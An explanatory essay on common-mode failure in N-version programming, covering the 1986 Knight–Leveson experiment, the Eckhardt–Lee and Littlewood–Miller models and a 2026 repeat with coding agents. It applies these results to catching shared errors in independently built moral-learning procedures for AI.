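# Common-mode failure and the use of independent procedures to detect value-learning errors

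## Why a moral learner may miss its own errors, and what a second one could show

Common-mode failure is the failure of several systems that were meant to be independent through one shared cause. Engineers guard against it in aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants, because a backup is little use if the fault that disables the main system also disables the backup. The same concern arises for artificial intelligence systems that learn moral values. A moral-learning procedure is a method by which an AI or an institution forms and revises its moral judgments from evidence, argument or feedback. A hospital ethics committee follows one when it rewrites its guidance after a hard case. Developers use another when they train a language model towards the answers that human raters prefer. A value-learning error is a gap between the values a procedure produces and the standard it should meet.

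*Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a system that learns to win raters' approval is aligned with the rating procedure and not necessarily with justice. If the raters share a prejudice, a model that reproduces it scores well, so the procedure itself may not reveal the error.

One possible remedy is N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several teams write the same program separately and the operator runs all the versions, then compares their outputs or takes a vote. For values, this would mean running several independently designed moral-learning procedures, or consulting diverse human institutions, and treating their disagreement as a warning. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) traces the idea to the old belief that two heads are better than one, and names Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating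 machines, as probably the first person to recommend using two "computers", meaning two people doing the same sums. This method can't detect an error that both people make because they learned the same wrong rule.

### Reflective equilibrium as a learning procedure

Moral philosophers already have a learning procedure, and its steps are explicit enough to examine separately. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, called it reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method normally admits only "considered" moral judgments, which come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also let the thinker discard judgments made with little confidence. The thinker then looks for general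 principles that account for the remaining judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the thinker may revise either, and keeps adjusting both until they agree. In the "wide" form of the method, which most of its defenders prefer, the principles must also hold up against rival principles, arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

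AI developers do something similar. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) matches considered judgments to human preference data, stakeholder feedback and hand-picked examples of good output, all of which developers filter for quality, consistency and bias.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into an algorithm. Their agent has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of principles. It starts from initial commitments C₀ and scores any later position by a weighted sum:

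Z = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the agent's commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the agent drops or denies its initial commitments. The score is a weighted average of the three. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given its theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and that the score never falls. In 500 simulated runs from random initial commitments, 95% ended in a position with the highest score available.

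The algorithm is good at removing contradictions. In one simulated case, the agent starts with four commitments, two of which conflict, and the algorithm drops the commitment that fits least well with the rest. The score does not depend on whether the dropped commitment was true.

### An error that passes every check

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an AI must learn whether the staff of a care home may lock residents' bedroom doors at night, to stop them from wandering and falling. It collects 300 statements: 100 from nurses, 100 from relatives and 100 from residents. Of the nurses, 65 approve of locking the doors; so do 65 of the relatives and 10 of the residents. The learner then applies its filter. Many residents sound frightened and all of them have a stake in the answer, so on a plain reading of Rawls's conditions their statements are not considered judgments, and the learner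 sets them aside. (Nurses have a stake too, since a locked door means a quieter night, but they write about it calmly and the filter lets them through.)

Of the 200 statements left, 130 approve. The principle the learner fits to them is that staff may restrict a resident's movements where this prevents injury. It treats the 70 dissenting statements as mistakes and revises them until judgments and principle agree.

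The learner then checks its work. It searches for contradictions and finds none, because the revisions have removed them. It tests the principle on statements it held back before the fitting, and the principle does equally well on these because they came through the same filter. It adds irrelevant details to the case, such as the colour of the doors, and gets the same answer. Last, it examines the filter by asking whether frightened residents are poor judges of their own interests. Its evidence is what nurses and relatives have written, and they describe the residents as confused, so the filter passes too.

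Norman Daniels, who did much to develop Rawls's method, proposed a rule against that last move. His independence constraint requires background theories to rest on different judgments from those that support the principle, since otherwise they add no support of their own. The learner's theory of who makes a reliable witness breaks this rule. But enforcing the rule would not bring the residents back, because the filter excluded them before C₀ was formed. The score has no term for what the learner discarded, so every revision can raise the score, and the final position can be perfectly faithful to C₀, without correcting the omission. This is a self-endorsed error, meaning one that is approved by the same procedure that produced it.

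Critics of reflective equilibrium have long raised a general form of this worry. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person's initial confidence in a belief is no reason to think it credible, so the method might produce only a coherent fiction. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the wide version of the method allows any relevant argument, including psychological evidence that some judgments come from prejudice, and that those judgments can be revised later. This is a fair reply if the learner encounters the right argument. In the care home, that argument would be that fear of being locked in is itself evidence about what being locked in is like, and the residents were the people best placed to make it.

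Suppose a second learner follows the same steps but gives every statement equal weight. Of 300 statements, 140 approve of locking and 160 object, so the principle that fits best is that staff may not lock residents in without their consent. The two learners now give opposite answers, which doesn't show which of them is wrong, but a reviewer who compares their records step by step will find the 100 statements the first learner filtered out. If the second learner had used the same filter, both would have approved of the locks and the comparison would not have revealed the error.

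### What counts as an error

How much the disagreement proves depends on the standard against which a result counts as wrong.

If the standard is moral truth, then whenever two learners give contradictory answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. This is the most favourable case for comparing learners, but philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) notes this disagreement and adds that anyone who scores a model's ethics tacitly assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them.

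Another standard is what people would endorse on ideal reflection. Disagreement is weaker evidence of error under this standard, because careful people may reflect and still reach different conclusions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities of ten agents. Each agent starts with a rule and uses it to sort a series of cases, some of which carry an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When rule and intuition conflict, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or apply it more or less strictly. The design guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium. When the agents began with diverse rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria, and even a shared starting rule did not guarantee agreement, though no agent had misapplied the method. The agents did not talk to one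 another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely by doing so, so the simulation may overstate how far people would diverge. Still, under this standard, two learners may disagree because one of them is at fault or because reflection on the question has no single outcome. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's advice for such disagreements is to find the point where the two lines of thought parted and ask which choice there was better. That question has a fairly clear answer in the care home, but in other cases one might examine both choices and be content with either.

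The standard can also be what the designers intended. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They warn that a given version could have harmful values or mistaken views, which humans must be able to identify and correct. If two learners built to one such description disagree, at least one has departed from it or the description leaves the point open, and the designers can often say which. But designers have blind spots. If they wanted the residents' testimony left out, a learner that leaves it out has made no error by this standard, even if it does badly by the other two.

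### Voting, comparing and the missing oracle

Engineers use disagreement between versions in two ways. With masking, they let a majority vote override a faulty version so that the system keeps running. With detection by comparison, they treat any disagreement as a sign that something needs checking. Littlewood and colleagues describe systems in which versions run in pairs. If the outputs of a pair differ, that pair takes itself out of service and another takes over. They caution that a disagreement does not always mean there is a design fault, since a temporary hardware fault can cause one and two correct versions occasionally differ.

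The choice between voting and comparison matters a good deal for moral learners. If three learners assess the care home, two with the filter and one without, a vote approves the locks by two to one and discards the only answer that took the residents into account. Comparing the answers flags the case, but someone then has to decide what to do about it, which is a separate problem.

In software, testers can sometimes make that decision by scoring the versions against an oracle, a trusted source of correct answers. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Multiplication can serve as the oracle for a program that squares numbers. For most programs, nobody can know all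 the right answers, so a perfect oracle exists only in theory. Testers instead use written specifications, known relations between outputs or, as a last resort, human judgment.

Moral questions lack most of these substitutes. Researchers have no shared record of what the main moral theories require in particular cases, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate moral reasoning in AI. A model may therefore do well on one test of consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide what is right, and badly on another, with no clear basis for comparing the results. Researchers usually rely on human judgment instead. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, consider it reasonably reliable in clear cases, but they report that AI-written answers now contaminate online surveys; one study traced up to 45% of submissions to language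 models. To the extent that this happens, the human answers begin to share errors with the models they are used to test. Using one language model to judge another, which they compare to students marking each other's homework, does not solve the problem, they argue, because one would first have to know that the judge has the ability being tested.

Kilov and colleagues address this by testing for stability. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generate 4,532 short moral cases and selected a balanced set of 1,000. They then added distractions meant to be morally irrelevant, and compared the considerations that eight language models listed before and after. The number of considerations often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This is useful evidence that the models are robust to noise, but it can't establish that the considerations were right in the first place. For that, Kilov and colleagues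 rely on earlier comparisons with human answers. The care-home learner would pass such a test despite its error, just as it passed its own.

### Three learners and a shared cause

Without an oracle, the most worrying errors are those that all the learners share, because no disagreement prompts anyone to check. How often these errors occur depends heavily on whether the learners' mistakes have a common cause. Suppose three learners answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 1% of them. Learners that are wrong on the same question always give the same wrong answer, because there are only two possible answers.

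If the three fail independently, an error by one does not change the chance of an error by another. The chance that at least two are wrong is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or 0.0001%. An experiment with 27 programs tested the assumption of independence in 1986.

If a shared cause, such as a common filter on testimony, accounts for a tenth of each learner's errors, it misleads all three at once on 0.1% of questions, and each learner fails independently on another 0.9%. A majority is then wrong on about 0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)², or roughly 0.12% of questions, and all three are wrong on just over 0.1%.

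| Out of one million questions | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| The learners disagree | 29,700 | about 26,800 |
| The majority is wrong | 298 | about 1,240 |
| All three are wrong and nothing flags it | 1 | about 1,000 |

The shared cause raises the majority's errors about fourfold and the undetected errors about a thousandfold. When failures are independent, comparing the learners' answers lets through 1 error where a vote lets through 298, provided that someone settles the flagged questions correctly. With the shared cause, comparison lets through only about a fifth fewer errors than voting. Three learners are still much better than one, which would make 10,000 errors with no warning, but adding more learners with the same flaw cannot bring undetected errors below 1,000. An operator would not easily notice the problem by counting disagreements, because they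 fall by about a tenth, as they also would if the learners had improved.

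## The 1986 experiment with 27 programs and the models that explain it

Early advocates of N-version programming assumed that separately written versions would fail independently and so would rarely fail together. Some engineers concluded that developers could test two versions by running them against each other and accepting any output on which both agreed. Others argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one proposal was to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, a pair of programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways turned signals in the Gothenburg area red whenever its two programs disagreed.

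*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, computer scientists at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, ran it because they suspected that people tend to make mistakes at the same points in a hard problem even when they work apart. Earlier experiments could not settle the question. In two of them, the experimenters counted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so they could not have found an error that the versions shared.

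### One specification, 27 programs

The task came from an aerospace company and concerned a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar reflections as points on a plane. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers according to settings supplied with the input and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, including those from the intermediate steps.

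Twenty-seven seniors and graduate students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project and answered their questions only by email. They let the students consult any reference books, because two companies might also use the same books. They had also rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment elsewhere exposed ambiguities in it, so that badly worded requirements would be less likely to cause shared mistakes.

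Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers, for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program had a different set of cases, because a common set might have removed shared faults, which the experiment was meant to detect.

The 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs, which Knight and Leveson equate to about twenty years of operation. They checked the results against a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests and a detailed review. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold version's. This comparison would have missed an error common to all 28 programs, but such an error would only have added to the evidence against independence.

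### How often the programs failed together

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was wrong on just under 1%. Most students had underestimated how reliable their own programs were.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Under independence, the individual failure rates imply about 126. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson calculated

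z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs with coincident failures, n is the number of tests and P is the probability, under independence, that at least two of the 27 versions fail on the same input. The result expresses the gap in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and they obtained 100.51.

Exactly two versions failed on 551 of the 1,255 inputs, exactly three failed on 343, and eight failed on each of two others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom can't explain them.

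Their published counts are detailed enough to work out how every possible pair and trio would have done on average.

| Average failures per million inputs | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| A single version fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both versions in a pair fail | 13 | 0.36 |
| At least two versions in a trio fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| All three versions in a trio fail | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

A majority vote among three versions would have reduced failures about nineteenfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. The gap is much wider for failures of all three, which occurred about 7,000 times as often as they would have under independence.

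However, these figures are rather encouraging for detecting failures by comparison. When an average version failed, a second one chosen at random usually did not, so their outputs differed. Comparing the two would have exposed at least 98% of the first version's failures. The true share may be higher, because the table counts two versions as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers, which a comparison would also catch.

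Results varied a lot around the average. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A developer who happened to pair version 8 with version 20 would have caught version 8's failures only where the two programs gave different wrong answers.

### Shared faults and shared failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults found in only one program were often slips. For example, one programmer typed the wrong index in a single place, which made the program fail 1,297 of the million tests.

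The shared faults they describe came from mistakes in reasoning. One condition requires the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by taking one point as the vertex and measuring the angle between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if the vertex lies between them. The points are in line in both cases, but more than one programmer checked only for zero. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

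Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a poor understanding of geometry and an incomplete analysis of the possible cases, not to the specification, which correctly required points on a straight line. A moral learner could make the same kind of mistake if it checked only whether a patient had agreed to a treatment or refused it, and overlooked the case where nobody had asked the patient.

When programmers share a misconception, their programs do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it go wrong in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

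In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programs with apparently different logical errors still tended to fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. A reviewer who looked only for identical mistakes in two programs would therefore have missed some causes of shared failures.

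Many of the surviving faults were shared. One hypothesis in the 1986 paper is that compilers and tests catch most random slips but leave the mistakes that come from typical human misconceptions, which the people who write the tests may hold too. If this is right, the errors that remain after a careful learner checks itself may be the ones a second learner is most likely to share, rather than unusual errors that the second learner could find.

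### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

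The critics complained mainly that the students had not followed a proper N-version method. Avizienis wrote that the numbers measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". Joseph added that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the definition in Avizienis's own earlier papers, and that their programs were better than his group's. Individual versions in one UCLA experiment had failed on 27% of test cases, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those cases may have been chosen for difficulty. They had deliberately kept the acceptance test short so that it would not remove the faults they wanted to study. One Irvine participant had more than ten years' experience as a scientific programmer, but that person's program still shared failures with the program of a Virginia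 student who had no professional experience.

The critics also cited a UCLA study of flight-control software that had different results. Six teams using six programming languages removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA team had not tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the designs were practically the same. Their own specification was six pages long because they had left out all advice on how to solve the problem.

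Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, because three versions that are wrong in three different ways cannot form a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when it needs one. They are surely right about an aircraft in flight. But the distinction between similar and different errors matters if the purpose of comparing versions is to raise a warning, since three different wrong answers from three learners would still alert the operator. It matters less for moral questions with only two possible answers, where learners that are both wrong must agree.

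Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because, he argued, nobody could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published the full specification. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since used it to repeat the study with programs written by language models.

In an earlier follow-up from the US space agency NASA, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. Kelly belonged to the team, which also found that failures were not independent, according to Knight and Leveson. The size of the benefit is less clear. The failure rates Knight and Leveson quote imply that a trio of versions was about thirty times as reliable as a single version, whereas Bishop (1995), in *Review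 of Software Design Diversity*, puts the gain at about fourfold.

Some of the evidence favours the critics. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which covers the same twenty programs, reports that fewer than 12% of their 61 faults were correlated and that proper testing would easily have caught most of those. Bishop also describes a flight-control experiment that used a stricter version of the UCLA method. After the first round of acceptance testing, the average trio was about 13 times as reliable as a single version. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Better development can evidently remove many shared errors, though in this case it left few errors of any kind to find by comparing programs.

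Bishop adds a reason to think that the missile task exaggerates the problem. Its specification contains many steps in which the result is "yes" if any one of several conditions holds. If a program wrongly evaluates one condition as "no", the mistake affects the result only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. Two programs with unrelated internal errors will therefore tend to fail together. Bishop estimates that this effect alone could raise coincident failures ten- or a hundredfold above the independent rate, and suggests that the missile task may be close to a worst case.

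Moral rules often have this structure too. Suppose a hospital may share a patient's records if the patient consents, a court orders it or someone's life is in danger. Two learners that each misunderstand a different one of these exceptions will both give the right answer whenever the third applies. Comparing their reasons as well as their verdicts could reveal these errors earlier.

Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics and some of their followers supposed. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one program and said that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that a system of several versions may be less reliable than that assumption implies, not that N-version programming fails. They advised against using N-version programming in systems where lives are at stake until more evidence was available.

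### Why separate work does not give separate failures

The experiment showed that the programs' failures were dependent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, both at NASA, had already published an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They showed that versions can fail together even if their developers have no contact with or influence on one another, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft control software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions.

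Of all the programs that people might write to a given specification, some proportion θ(x) would fail on input x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the difficulty function. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on that input.

Now choose two versions at random and independently of each other. On a particular input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². So far, the failures are independent. But the operator does not know which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average gives

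P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. E[θ] is the chance that a single random version fails on a random input. Its square is the chance that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is the amount by which the actual chance exceeds it.

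The variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. Unless difficulty is constant, then, two versions developed in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee consider constant difficulty unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the point with coins. Suppose two coins each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, because 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes the second condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the other coin more likely too.

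The same reasoning gives the chance that a second version fails once the first has failed:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

The first failure is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance of another.

An input can be difficult in this sense even if it looks simple to developers. If 60% of developers share a misconception, θ is at least 0.6 on every input where it causes failure. Eckhardt and Lee showed that on inputs where more than half the population fails, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If eleven learners vote on a yes-or-no question where θ is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

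Comparing the learners' answers works much better on the same question. It gives no warning of an error only if all eleven learners are wrong, which has probability 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. Across all questions, the chance that N learners are all wrong is E[θᴺ]. This never rises as N increases, but it can't fall below the share of questions on which every learner in the population is wrong.

### Easy and hard moral questions

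To apply the model to values, suppose that an organisation can build any number of moral learners by one method. Suppose also that every question they answer is yes-or-no and has a right answer by the standard the organisation has adopted. If two learners both get a question wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

Suppose that 90% of the questions are easy, and a learner gets each of them wrong with probability 0.001. The other 10% are hard, and it gets each of those wrong with probability 0.1. If the method filters out frightened witnesses, as the first care-home learner did, the hard questions might be the ones those witnesses know best.

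A single learner is wrong with probability

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

Independence would put the chance of a shared error at 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual chance is

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

In a million questions, the two learners share about 1,000 errors, compared with the 119 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly all of these shared errors are on the hard questions. When one learner is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong rises from about 1% to about 9%.

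The learners in this example share errors because the method makes the same questions hard for every learner built with it. They did not copy each other, and they could have seen different testimony. The second learner is still useful, because it disagrees with the first in about 91% of the cases where the first is wrong. But an organisation that assumed independence would expect to catch 99% of them, and would underestimate the number of undetected errors by a factor of more than eight.

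### Making different questions hard

One way to reduce shared errors is to build the learners by different methods, so that they find different questions hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to cover this. They give each method its own difficulty function. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a random version built by method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. On any one input the chance that both fail is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over all inputs gives

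P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, negative if they tend to be easy for B, and zero if difficulty for A and difficulty for B have no linear relation. If A and B are the same method, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions built by different methods could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

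Return to the two learners, and suppose now that the second comes from a method that gives every statement equal weight. It may do well where frightened people know best but badly where a large, mildly inconvenienced majority outnumbers the few people who are seriously harmed. Suppose each method finds a tenth of the questions hard, with the same error rates as before, and that the two tenths do not overlap. Both methods find the remaining 80% easy. The chance of a shared error is then

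0.1 × (0.1 × 0.001) + 0.1 × (0.001 × 0.1) + 0.8 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00002

This is about a sixth of the figure expected under independence and about one forty-eighth of the figure for two learners built by the same method. Each learner's own error rate is unchanged.

Two real methods would probably fall between these extremes. For instance, both learners here rely on recorded statements, so both may struggle with questions about people who left none.

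| Overlap between the hard tenths, per million questions | Both learners wrong | Learners disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (one method) | 1,001 | 19,798 |
| Half | 511 | 20,778 |
| A tenth, as chance would give | 119 | 21,562 |
| None | 21 | 21,758 |

As the overlap between methods shrinks, shared errors fall almost in proportion until little overlap remains, so it is worth making the methods even partly different. The number of disagreements hardly changes, so counting them would reveal little, as in the earlier example of three learners.

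### When forcing diversity helps

This is the theoretical case for forced diversity, the deliberate use of different data, methods or assumptions. It has a simple mathematical core. The square of a difference is never negative, so E[(θ_A − θ_B)²] ≥ 0. Expanding the square and rearranging gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

The left side is the joint failure rate of a mixed pair. The right side is the average of the joint failure rates of a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the two unmixed pairs do on average. If the unmixed pairs have the same joint failure rate, mixing either lowers that rate or leaves it unchanged, which is why Littlewood describes the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case.

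Pairing a good method with a bad one can produce more shared errors than using the good method twice, and the inequality does not rule this out. Suppose that method B in the example is wrong on 15% of the questions that A finds hard, and on 30% of a different tenth. B does better on A's hard questions than on its own, but still worse than A does. A mixed pair would share about 1,530 errors per million, against 1,001 for two learners built by method A. Littlewood and colleagues warn about this trade-off, and add that developers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods in enough detail to calculate it.

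Limited evidence suggests that failures can be negatively related in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs, and a negative one in a separate experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. Bishop gives a more natural case from a project on reactor-protection software. One program had a fault that could only produce a wrong 1, and another had a fault in a similar function that could only produce a wrong 0. Whatever the right answer was, at most one of these faults could cause an error, so they never made both programs fail together.

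The equivalent for moral judgments would be one learner that errs only by permitting too much and another that errs only by forbidding too much. They could never both be wrong on a yes-or-no question, so every error would show up as a disagreement. Real learners are unlikely to err so consistently in one direction, but the example shows that a second learner can be a good check on the first without being more accurate.

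With more than two learners, the best mix of methods depends on whether the operator compares their answers or counts votes. Littlewood and Miller derived a rule for allocating methods in systems that succeed if at least one version is right. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the best design, other things being equal, uses every available method and spreads them as evenly as possible. For example, five versions built by methods A, A, B, B and C are better than five built by A, A, A, B and C. The rule applies directly to detection by comparison on yes-or-no questions, because one correct learner is enough to produce a disagreement when the others are wrong.

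Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two out of three versions must be right. Three versions built by different methods can produce a less reliable majority than three built by the same method. For instance, if method A is nearly always right on a question and methods B and C are usually wrong, three versions built by A are more reliable than one built by each method.

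## The same experiment repeated with AI coding agents in 2026

N-version programming stayed rare after the 1980s largely because each extra version cost about as much as the first. A coding agent, a language model equipped to edit files and run programs, can now write another version cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 missile-interceptor experiment with agents in place of students.

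The researchers gave the original specification to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 models in total, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each model attempted the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received fifteen worked examples but no advice on algorithms. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, twelve delivered no program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

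Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and scored them against their own reference program. The average program failed on 387 inputs, compared with 702 for the students' programs, and 27 programs never failed.

### Eighteen programs, one set of inputs

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The gap is 29.2 standard deviations, compared with about 100 in 1986, but this measure does not show how concentrated the failures were. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, and coincidental overlaps between its failures and those of other programs account for roughly three-quarters of the expected 115. The count also treats an input on which two programs failed the same as one on which eighteen failed.

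The totals that Ron and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct which programs failed together:

| Number of programs | Inputs on which each one fails |
|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 16 | The same 419 |
| 1 | Those 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | Those 419 and 10,050 others |
| 2 | The same 10 |
| 1 | About 435 that no other program fails on |

In the 2026 experiment, each of the 419 inputs caused 18 of the 48 programs to fail, whereas in 1986 no input caused more than eight of the 27 to fail. Using different vendors and languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 87 came from different agent systems and 81 were in different languages. Among the programs that passed the acceptance test, only Codex's had no failures.

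### The wrong circle

The eighteen programs share a mistake in geometry. Three of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake caused failures in two of them. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three points. The faulty programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger whenever the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees.

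The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line, so the circle that passes through all three is large, with a radius of 13. A smaller circle, of radius 5 and centred on (5, 0), contains them all. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they don't.

The fault rarely causes a failure. The simpler of the two affected conditions is of the kind Bishop criticised. It holds if at least one set of three points fails to fit, so a program that misjudges one set can still give the right answer because of another. With 419 failures in a million inputs, an acceptance test of 200 random cases had only about an 8% chance of exposing the fault.

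Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and related models as possible reasons for shared failures. The problem is also used as a university exercise, and *Launch Interceptor Program*, for example, adapts the 1986 specification for students writing in C. The models may therefore have learned from students' solutions, including wrong ones, though nobody has tested this.

### What voting removed

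Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every possible trio of the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The reconstruction above explains both the gain and its limit. A trio that contains two of the eighteen programs loses the vote on all 419 inputs, whatever the third program does. The number of such trios is

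C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Another 46 trios contain both of the programs that share ten failures. That leaves 11,844 of the 17,296 trios with no failures, which is exactly the number Ron and colleagues report. Their mean follows too: (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99.

Of the average program's 387 failures, 157 were on the 419 shared inputs and 230 were on others. Voting reduced the failures on shared inputs only to 131, but it reduced the rest almost to zero. Most of those 230 came from the one very poor program, which a longer acceptance test would have been an easier way to screen out. That program had about a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random cases and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

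Larger panels would lower the mean slowly. With five programs instead of three, it would fall to about 111, because a random panel of five still has a 27% chance of containing at least three of the eighteen.

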